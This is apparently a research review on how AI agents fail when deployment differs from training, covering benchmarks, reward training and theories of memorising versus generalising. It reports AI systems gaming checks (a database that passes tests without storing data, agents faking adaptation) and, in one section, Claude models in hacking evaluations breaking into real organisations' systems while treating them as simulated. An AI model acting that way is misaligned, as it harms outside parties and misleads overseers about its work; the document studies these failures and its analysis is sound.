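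The AgentLM models, which had trained on such records, did badly in a simulated online shop when the actions were renamed. The mid-sized model scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, without this training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 respectively. In a similar test of other fine-tuned models, "click" was renamed "press", and one agent kept issuing "click" even though the shop's replies listed the valid actions. These results connect the failure to training more directly than AGNI does, since AGNI doesn't test where an assumption came from.

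The pattern had exceptions. In another version of the shop, Qwen3-14B scored 9.6 before fine-tuning and 88.9 afterwards. It still scored above 80 with either set of new names, so most of what it had learned did not depend on the wording. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 in the first shop when symbols replaced the names.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for each action and measured which they used more often. In a simulated household, the mid-sized AgentLM used the old names about 15 times as often as the new ones. In the shop, where its score had collapsed, it showed no preference. A preference for the old names therefore explains some of the failures, but apparently not the largest.

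In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a longer list of changes on agents they had trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Some tools kept a familiar name but had a description that forbade their use. Others kept their name but did something different, such as multiplying by 0.1 instead of the 0.5 used in training. Agents trained on examples and agents trained by reward both did worse under such changes. Those trained on examples relied heavily on the names of tools. Those trained by reward paid more attention to what the tools did but were poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. AGNI cannot detect this failure because it keeps only solvable tasks. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what tools do after the agent has worked out how to use them, so the agent has to revise something it learned minutes earlier.

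When testers choose the changes beforehand, an equally good score after a tool changes doesn't show whether the agent adapted or never needed the tool. Their list also includes only the changes they thought of. In one of AGNI's tasks, an agent has to merge two versions of a website, and the version-control program Git silently reapplies an earlier decision to keep an outdated biography. Hardly anyone would put that on a general list of changes, and it matters only to an agent that merges with Git.

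A fixed list, however, can include changes that turn out to be harmless, so it can show how often a certain kind of change hurts the agent, which AGNI cannot do because it discards the harmless ones. The compilers can also choose changes that are relevant to actual use, as *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does by basing its list on failures documented in working systems. A list written before anyone has seen a run is also better for testing predictions about failure, because nobody has picked its entries for their effect on the agent.

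### Training agents on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to produce training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that here rewards an agent for attempts that pass the grader. One version was trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Two others were trained on 8,000 tasks, half of which had changed environments. The "paired" set contained the same 4,000 tasks in both forms, while no task in the "unpaired" set appeared in both. A further version was trained on the ordinary tasks with ECHO, which also trains the agent to predict what the terminal will display. The table shows results on Endless Terminals tasks that were not used to train any of the versions.

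| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Changed as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half changed, unpaired, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half changed, paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary reward training widened the gap by more than 16 points, but both before and after training, the agent succeeded on changed tasks about one fifth as often as on original ones (last column). This suggests that training added skill, about a fifth of which carried over, and did not make the agent more brittle. Practice in changed environments raised that fraction to about a half, without adding training tasks or reducing success on the original ones. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern on a smaller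 scale, with a gap of 40.7 points after ordinary training and 31.6 after paired training.

ECHO did almost as well on the changed tasks without practising on any, and much better on the original ones. Whether its larger gap is a disadvantage depends on how common changes are. If a share c of an agent's tasks involve a change, overall success in per cent is

- ECHO on ordinary tasks: 68.7 − 42.4c
- GRPO on paired tasks: 59.8 − 30.4c.

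ECHO performs better unless at least about three quarters of the tasks involve a change. A developer who chose between these two agents by the size of the gap would almost always pick the worse one. The obvious next step is to combine the two methods.

The improvement may also be specific to AGNI. The test tasks were new, but the same system designed the changes for both training and testing, so the agents may have learned which kinds of obstacle it tends to produce. On TB-Lite, which was not a source of training tasks, success on changed tasks was 2.7 per cent after ordinary training and only 5.0 per cent after paired training.

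Singh and colleagues next tried to teach the agent how to adapt. They had it label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and trained it on the paired tasks with no extra reward for using the labels. Success on changed tasks rose to 37.9 per cent. They then added rewards for particular patterns of behaviour, including one for trying a new fix after a failure and a command labelled as diagnosis or revision. The agent learned to supply such a label within two commands after a failure 88 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The reward had created a new shortcut, in which the agent appeared to adapt without adapting better.

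Engländer and colleagues had less success with training. They fine-tuned agents on three kinds of example runs: ones that began with exploratory steps, ones in which files disappeared and later returned, and ones in which the agent had to recover from inserted misleading steps. None made agents more likely to use the answers they found. Lv and colleagues report that adding unexpected results and altered tool names to training examples made their agents more robust, so imitating examples is not necessarily the problem.

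A more likely explanation is that only AGNI's changed tasks require a new strategy. An agent that sticks to its old strategy fails them, so reward training favours agents that find another. An agent that ignores an injected answer can still solve the task in the usual way, and nothing in its training penalises the habit. Testing the agents trained on AGNI's changed environments with solution injection would help to show what they have learned. They should use the injected answers more often than agents trained on ordinary tasks if they have learned to pay attention to their surroundings in general, but not if they have only learned to get past obstacles.

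## What realistic tests and real incidents add

AGNI and solution injection each make one known change to a task, so the tester knows what to investigate when an agent fails. In ordinary use, many conditions differ from training at once, and usually nobody has listed them. Tests that imitate ordinary use, and real incidents, can therefore reveal failures that no tester thought of. But it is harder to tell which assumption failed, or whether a false assumption caused the failure at all.

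### Unstated requirements and wrong conditions

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give two reasons why software can pass its tests and still fail its users. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. A model gap is a difference between the conditions that the tests assume and those the software meets in use. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.)

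Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI system assigned to speed one up made it about six times faster. The new program passed every correctness test but no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated each value as needed.

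Both gaps contributed. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users put in, and the test values were predictable, unlike real data. Unpredictable values would have exposed the trick but left the written requirements incomplete. Writing down the requirement without changing the test values would not have exposed it.

The system found this shortcut-like program by repeatedly testing programs on the benchmark, so the example does not show that a model had learned the trick in training.

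Another of their cases involves only a requirement gap. An AI system had to balance the work among the parts of a network, and it improved its score by giving some parts no work. This solution would have failed its users even in conditions identical to the test, because the score measured the wrong thing. More realistic conditions would not have revealed that.

Tests can also miss a case in which a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. A formal proof can close it, and for a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, so can testing all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The other two gaps are harder to close, because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and nobody can find what a description of the world omits by studying the description. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar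 division. It proposes closing the evaluation gap by hiding the tests from whoever builds the software, and leaves the other two to human approval and evidence from running systems.

### Visible examples and unseen tests

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, hid most of their tests in this way. They gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other agents. In ten tasks the coding agent had to build a new agent, in ten it had to add features to an existing product, and in five it had to raise the score of an agent that already worked. For the first two kinds, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six unseen cases, some of which tested parts of the requirement that the examples didn't cover.

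Eleven of the 50 attempts to create a new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In the improvement tasks, the selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones, although both sets came from the same pool.

In 157 of 270 recorded runs on unseen cases (58 per cent), the new agents produced nothing that the researchers could grade, nearly always because they crashed or ran out of time. Reading the source code would not have revealed this. A model that graded the code without running it gave an average of 44.2 to agents that scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 to the rest, excluding the weakest builder.

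Other agents worked but fitted the visible cases too closely. Wang and colleagues found this in 14 of the 25 improvement attempts and in 13 of the 33 feature attempts that delivered anything. In one attempt, the builder wrote a plan for each category of office task in the examples and chose between the plans by keyword. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

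Shortcuts and execution failures overlap. One builder had to create an agent that answers business questions from a database. It delivered a program that looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for them. The program scored 96 on the examples. On five of the six unseen cases, it stopped immediately because it did not recognise the request, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist. A count of crashes would record six execution failures, although the shortcut caused them.

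The drop in scores also overstates how much the builders overfitted. When they built new agents, the unseen cases covered more of the requirement than the examples did. In the improvement tasks, the researchers kept the version that scored highest on the visible cases, and in 19 of 25 attempts that version led the next best by at most one solved case. The highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new cases.

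More examples helped only up to a point. In two tasks, translating scientific PDFs and making slides, one builder received different numbers of examples:

| Examples given | PDF translation | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

Each score averages three attempts, and attempts under the same conditions sometimes differed greatly, so the drop for slides may be due to chance. Four examples are also far too few to test whether variety eventually removes shortcuts.

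The builders had the full requirement in writing, so unstated wishes do not explain these results. They lacked a way to check the parts that the examples did not cover, though they could have written more tests themselves. When they were told to do so, the average for PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but the difference is within the variation between attempts.

### Everyday requests in a cluttered workspace

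Most people don't write detailed requirements before they ask an assistant for something. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) warns that tests with carefully written requests may not show how an agent handles vague instructions or missing information. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use, with 100 tasks based on more than ten million requests that people had made to personal assistants. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace holds 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that someone has booked the whole restaurant for that evening.

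The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. This came to 53,100 runs, excluding one model-harness pairing that did not work. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across harnesses, at 62.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes tied for the best result of any single pairing, at 65.3 per cent.

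These scores do not show how often a learned strategy failed to fit its surroundings. In the restaurant task, agents picked the right place in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent did not name the files behind its choice, which the request required. Those agents failed to follow instructions, but they had dealt correctly with the conflicting records. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of failures across the benchmark involved missing information, and that in 87 per cent of those the agent had already collected it.

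Results from repeated attempts support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1 per cent of tasks, and in all three on 48.8 per cent. So on about a quarter of tasks, it both passed and failed under the same conditions. A false assumption that the model always makes would not produce such mixed results.

Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9 per cent) failed a safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply. This figure may partly reflect incomplete answers, because some of the safety criteria partly measure completeness. For example, one requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the child fails it. The language model that graded the runs may also have been too strict. When people independently graded a sample of the same safety decisions, they agreed with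 81 of the model's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The true rate may therefore be lower, though 17 decisions are too few to estimate by how much.

The comparison of harnesses shows how hard it is to find a cause in such a test. Harness averages differed by less than three points, but some models' results varied much more. GPT-6.1 Sol passed between 62.6 and 64.7 per cent of runs in four harnesses but 53.2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code, where the other two OpenAI models also did worst. Training may have fitted OpenAI's models to a different harness, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well in Pi and Hermes as in OpenAI's own Codex, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models did best in Claude Code. Nobody outside the companies knows which harnesses each model was trained in, and Koc and colleagues point out that changing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the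 runtime together.

In tests of longer conversations, another language model often plays the user, as in one of the AgentSWE improvement tasks. This simulated user is part of the assumed conditions, and so a possible source of a model gap. If simulated customers always have their order number ready, an agent that cannot cope without one will look reliable. A tester could give the same agents the same tasks with real customers and compare both the success rates and the ranking of the agents. A simulation that raised every agent's score equally could still identify the best one, but it would be less useful if it favoured agents that write like the simulated user.

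### Models that treated real systems as part of an exercise

Testers can make false assumptions too. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking skills with exercises in which the model has to find a secret on a target computer. In four incidents, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real organisations' systems. In the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It revised that judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

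The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model described the real internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed that outside systems were part of the exercise, but did not call them simulated. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a harness error stopped it from ending the task.

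Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Its main evidence about Mythos 5 comes from three experiments:

- The researchers showed each result that the model had received to a separate copy of it, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for 1 per cent.
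- They replayed a decision with added signs that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before.
- They inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

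Alternatively, the models may have relied on a heuristic that fitted their training environment but failed in a real one. Models do much of their training in simulated settings, where their actions can't harm anyone outside. The belief that "this is only an exercise" is nearly always true in those settings, and a model loses nothing by acting on it.

Anthropic looked for such a habit in its training records and found a little evidence. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused bad conduct by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks with a flaw that sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. Two of the incidents similarly began when the model could no longer reach its target. The low rate is weak evidence against the habit, because it excludes episodes in which a model correctly believed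 it was in a simulation and behaved well. Anthropic found no single root cause. Adding training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which shows that training can weaken the behaviour but doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

The habit explains some of the models better than others. The research model's belief clearly affected whether it stopped. When the researchers added a statement to its reasoning that the internet was real, it stopped in every replay, and when they added one that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. Mythos 5 mostly continued regardless of the added evidence, although a direct statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet did stop it from taking the same route. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice on the company's system that access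 was forbidden cut the rate of contact from 69 to 23 per cent.

All four incidents would fit a broader habit of treating anything within reach as part of the exercise. But sceptics about mismatch would point out that such a description is easy to find after reading the records. Anthropic's terms have a similar weakness, because calling a model reckless mostly restates what it did. The experiments are more informative than the labels because they show which changes made the models stop.

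The instructions were also false, and this weakens the first experiment in particular. The separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result without the original instructions, so nobody had told them that there was no internet access. They lacked the model's earlier commitments, but also its best reason for believing in a simulation. Suppose that the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that the surroundings are simulated, and that each sign of reality is three times as likely if they are real. After one sign, the odds are still 33 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and it is reasonable to explain the sign away. After ten independent signs, they are

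3¹⁰ / 99 = 59,049 / 99 ≈ 596 to 1

in favour of reality. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so a false briefing can explain why it began with the belief but hardly why it kept it. The signs were not fully independent, however, because a sufficiently elaborate simulation would have produced all of them.

Krentsel and colleagues, who wrote before Anthropic revised its account, find both gaps in the first three incidents. The testers wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated, and nobody had told the models to stop if the evidence contradicted the instructions. This is a fair description of the testers' mistakes, but Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real. Such behaviour also does not require an accidental connection. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took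 unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Repeating the exercise with true and false instructions could separate the explanations, but a safe version has to be simulated, so a model that believes it is in a simulation is right. Anthropic met this problem when it recreated the conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. These rates may therefore be poor evidence of what the models would do if they believed that everything was real.

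The incidents revealed a combination that Anthropic had never tested, an exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests before release. The incidents do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because they arose in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards.

Edited replays start from a real event and change one thing, so they provide some of the control that an incident lacks. The table compares them with the other designs.

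| Design | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Can it attribute failure to a particular assumption? | How closely it resembles use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | One cue in a question | The task | Yes, if the edit changes nothing else | Slightly |
| AGNI | One condition that a successful strategy relied on | Instruction and grader | Yes | Moderately, but it keeps only changes that defeat the old solution |
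| Solution injection | Whether a ready-made answer is available | Task and grader | Partly: it shows that agents ignore the answer, but not why | Slightly, since few workspaces contain one |
| AgentSWE | Visible or unseen cases | The requirement and the finished agent | Only after someone reads the code and logs | Moderately |
| ShellBench | Model, harness and reasoning effort | Tasks and criteria | No | Closely in its requests and files, though the workspaces are constructed |
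| Real instead of simulated users | Who gives the instructions | Agent and task | Only to the simulated user as a whole | Closely |
| Edited replay of an incident | One piece of evidence or one instruction | The record up to that point | Yes, for the next few steps | Moderately, because later results are simulated |
| Real incident | Nothing by design | Nothing | Rarely, without follow-up experiments | Fully in its consequences, even if the task was an exercise |

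## Whether mismatch predicts failures in advance

After a model fails, someone can nearly always find a difference between its training and deployment environments that would explain the failure, as with Anthropic's four incidents. The sceptics' complaint would be much weaker if researchers could predict where a model will fail and how badly.

### What counts as a prediction

"Agents do worse in unfamiliar surroundings" is nearly always true, and it would be true on almost any theory. A predictive claim should state four things before the test:

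- the strategy that the model uses
- the feature of the environment that the strategy relies on
- how that feature differs in the new setting
- the direction of the effect or, better, its size.

Correctly predicting that a score will fall is weak evidence that mismatch predicts failures, because most changes to a test lower scores. The evidence is stronger if the forecaster also names the wrong answer the model will give, or a change that won't lower the score. Predicting the size of the fall is riskier, because a forecast of 25 points is wrong if accuracy falls by five.

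Suppose a model relies on a shortcut whose cue is right 95 per cent of the time in training and 70 per cent in deployment, while a slower rule is right 85 per cent of the time in both.

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 95% | 70% |
| Slower rule | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut's lead | 10 points | −15 points |

The forecast is a 25-point drop in accuracy, to 70 per cent. With 200 test questions the standard error is about three points, so a score of 85 would clearly refute the forecast. The break-even validity is 85 per cent, so if the cue were right 88 per cent of the time in deployment, the shortcut would still be the better rule, even though it would do worse than in training.

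All of this assumes that the model keeps using the shortcut. If it switches to the slower rule on a share s of the questions, regardless of whether the cue is right, then

accuracy = 70(1 − s) + 85s = 70 + 15s.

The switching could also depend on the question. Suppose the two rules make their mistakes independently. A model that switched exactly when the cue was misleading would score 95.5 per cent (70 + 0.85 × 30), and nobody would notice a mismatch. If it switched exactly when the cue was right, it would score 59.5 per cent (0.85 × 70). Because of this selection problem, even a perfect measurement of the cue leaves a 36-point range of possible scores.

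### A formula for memorising and generalising

The most detailed forecast so far is about which of two strategies a network will use. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in three settings. In each, they drew D tasks from a wide distribution, with D between 4 and 4,096, and generated all the training sequences from those tasks.

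- Balls and urns: each task is an urn with its own mix of colours. The network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next colour.
- Linear regression: the network infers hidden weights from examples, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
- Classification: the network sees a series of labelled items and has to label one more, which is a noisy copy of an item in the series.

The two methods that Raventós and colleagues compared, dMMSE and ridge regression, have counterparts in the other settings. The memorising predictor, like dMMSE, considers only the D training tasks. The generalising predictor, like ridge regression, allows for any task in the wide distribution. For urns with m colours, after n balls of which n_k had colour k, the probability that the next ball has colour k is

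- memorising: p₁w₁(k) + … + p_D w_D(k)
- generalising: (n_k + 1) / (n + m).

Here w_d(k) is the share of colour k in urn d. The weight p_d is proportional to the probability that urn d would produce the balls seen so far, and the weights add up to 1. (The paper's appendix leaves m out of the second denominator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one.)

In a simple example, there are two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, the rest being blue. After three red balls and one blue from the first urn, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.76 and the generalising predictor gives 0.67, so the memorising predictor is closer to the true value of 0.80. Suppose the balls instead come from a new urn with 60 per cent red. After 60 red balls and 40 blue, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn and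 predicts 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 61/102, or 0.60. Memorising fits the training environment better but fails on an unfamiliar urn, however many balls are drawn.

As in the earlier regression experiments, the networks memorised when D was small and generalised when it was large. At intermediate values of D, they often generalised early in training and memorised later. Memorising nearly always gives the lower training loss, so why they generalised first needs explaining.

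Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's output as a mixture:

- output = p × memorising + (1 − p) × generalising
- p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))
- η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss. ΔK is its extra complexity, ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated each complexity by compressing the predictor's program, together with any data it needs, with four tools and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising program has to include the table of urns, so it grows with D. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler strategy. Later, the loss term can outweigh it.

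Only three numbers in the formula are fitted to the network's behaviour: α, which sets how quickly further training loses its effect, β, which sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ, which sets the scale. The researchers fitted them on 80 per cent of the combinations of N and D and held back the rest. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs on both the fitted and the held-back combinations. Across many network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes, the averages were an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 for classification. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula accounted for this with a smaller β.

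The held-back combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them was mostly a matter of filling gaps. A harder test is to predict when generalisation will fade. The two strategies are level when η = 0, which gives

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so N* should grow more than proportionally with D. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would make generalisation last 16 times as long. Testing this on the urns took two million training steps with 256 tasks and ten million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller numbers of tasks. The observed times grew more than proportionally and mostly followed the predicted curve. The last two departed from it because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues link this to their learning-rate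 schedule, which had kept shorter runs close to the theory but seemed to lose its effect in long ones.

The formula also implies that networks trained on very many tasks should still drift slowly towards memorising. The researchers observed this drift, although Raventós and colleagues had reported that extra training above their threshold only strengthens generalisation.

By the standard above, this succeeds because it names both strategies, ties the choice between them to measurable features of training, and gives numbers. But it does not yet predict failure. The fitted formula describes how networks continue sequences from training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave the extension to new tasks for later work. They also generated all the data, knew both candidate strategies before they started, and used tiny networks, which are advantages nobody has with a commercial model. Nobody can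 write down the memorising predictor for a language model's entire training text, let alone compress it.

### Circuits behind the two strategies

A formula can fit a network's outputs even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the formula's terms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks for the strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network could memorise the chains or generalise, in either case by counting single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

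The researchers cut each of the network's connections in turn and measured how much its predictions changed. They found a different circuit for each of the four strategies. The main memorising circuit summarises a sequence in a vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by a different chain, the network predicted as if its input came from that other chain.

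They also found two thresholds in the number of chains. Early in training, the networks generalised by counting single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then went on to memorise without ever learning to generalise by pairs. With more chains, they learned to generalise by pairs first and memorised later, and above roughly 7,000 they should never memorise. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and another method gave a figure closer to 5,000. Gibson and colleagues trace the second threshold to the limited capacity of the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into probabilities.

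They explain the first threshold as a race between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises by pairs. If so, the generalising circuit should need more chains to win when it learns more slowly. When the researchers slowed it down, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

This supports the idea that memorising and generalising are separate, competing strategies, but it complicates the explanation based on loss and complexity. Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the finished strategies, so the formula could account for the shift only with refitted parameters.

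Chance also limits prediction. At 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some soon learned to generalise by pairs, but others did not in the time allowed. Close to a threshold, even someone who knew all the training data could give only a probability that a particular network would learn to do so.

### Networks trained on everyday problems

Ecological rationality began as a theory about people, and a related method can test it on them. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, to write thousands of everyday learning problems, such as predicting weight from calorie intake. It then trained networks on these problems and compared the networks with people in 15 psychology experiments.

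About 75 per cent of the relationships between quantities in these problems were straight lines, most of them rising. Like people, the trained networks learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and both more easily than curves that go up and down.

The experiments on choosing between two options come closest to the work on take-the-best. One set of problems listed the features in order of importance, a second gave the direction of every feature, and a third did neither. Networks trained on the first set relied mostly on one feature, those trained on the second weighted features about equally, and those trained on the third fell in between. People had done the same in the corresponding conditions. Networks trained on hand-designed problems also showed this pattern, so it did not depend on the problems being natural. Nobody had given the networks a list of heuristics, so the structure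 of the problems was enough to produce these strategies. However, Jagadish and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, which leaves open how one person switches between strategies.

The researchers also estimated that, of several theories, their networks best explained the choices of 73 per cent of people in one choice experiment and 63 per cent in another. In an experiment on learning categories, the networks led only narrowly, at 43 per cent against 41 for an older theory. In another category-learning experiment, people sorted seven new items. The networks matched the majority on six and gave no clear classification for the seventh, which most people put in category B.

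The networks were built after the experiments were over, so these matches only explain existing data. For some comparisons, the researchers also adjusted the randomness of the networks' choices to fit the human results. Claude learned from text that people wrote, so the problems it generated may contain human assumptions as well as facts about the world. A stricter test would use the networks to predict people's errors in an environment that no experiment has tried.

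### Forecasts that ignore strategy

Working out a model's strategy takes a lot of work, and is worth doing for prediction only if simpler forecasts are less accurate. Older statistical theory limits the change in accuracy to the distance between the training and deployment environments. If 30 per cent of deployment cases have no counterpart in training, accuracy can change by up to 30 percentage points, but the bound does not determine whether it rises or falls.

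Ordinary test scores turned out to be far more informative. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise images, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. On a suitable scale, the two scores lay close to a straight line:

z(new accuracy) = a + b × z(ordinary accuracy),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model that scores 84 per cent on ordinary data should score 69 per cent on the new data, and one that scores 97.7 should score 93.3. R² was above 0.97 in eight of the ten comparisons in their main list.

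Drawing the line requires test results from other models in the new environment, so the method can forecast how the next model will do there, but not what will happen in an environment where nobody has tested anything. It also broke down on images of cancer tissue, where models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on new data. Shortcut features can have the same effect. The line may therefore be least reliable when models use shortcuts, which is when an account of their strategy would be most useful.

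Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* whether a language model's good result on one unfamiliar test predicts good results on others. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference and tested them on seven other collections, including HANS. One version of OPT, an open model from Meta, scored 86.0 per cent on one collection and 49.7 on another, where chance is 50.

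They then controlled for the ordinary score by calculating, at each point in training, how far a model's result on each test was above or below the result expected from its ordinary score. They compared these differences across tests. Models that did better than expected on one test sometimes did better than expected on another and sometimes worse, and the direction of the relationship between the same two tests could vary by model. A model that resists the word-overlap shortcut on HANS may therefore still fail elsewhere. The experiments covered one kind of task, with at most 128 training examples.

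The AGNI results allow a similar check on agents. The table shows how scores on the original tasks correlate with two other quantities across the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested.

| Task set | Original score and changed score | Original score and adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 0.92 | −0.69 |
| TB-Lite | 0.98 | −0.36 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | −0.08 |

Ordinary scores are therefore a good guide to which agents will do well after a change, despite a few reversals in the rankings, but a much poorer guide to how far an agent's score will fall. Even the correlations in the first column allow large errors for individual models. The best-fitting straight line for Endless Terminals predicts scores on the changed tasks of 44 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 29, and 62 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 74. All these correlations are rough because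 they are based on only seven models.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. In one task, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 had to decide whether a price lay between two limits. Earlier research had located the part of the network that holds the result of this comparison. The researchers changed the currency, transplanted the internal result from each new question into familiar questions, and checked whether the answers changed as the known mechanism implies. If so, they predicted that the model had answered the new question correctly.

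The researchers scored each method by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. For the changed currency, checking the mechanism scored 0.86 and the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63. Across five tasks, checking the mechanism was the best method on eight of ten changed versions. Its advantage was smaller on exam questions from many subjects, where they knew only part of the mechanism. With a distracting addition to those questions, checking the mechanism scored 0.81, compared with 0.77.

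So knowing a model's strategy adds information that its confidence lacks. But the method can predict whether an answer is right only after the model has been run on that question. A developer therefore could not use it before deployment to predict how many answers will be wrong, though it could flag doubtful answers for users.

### Scoring the main findings

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two open models on artificial reasoning problems until they answered every familiar kind correctly. On new combinations of familiar operations, one model scored 8.5 per cent and the other almost zero. After training on two-step problems, both also failed nearly every problem with one or three steps. Mismatch explains the one-step failures and difficulty does not, because one-step problems should be easier.

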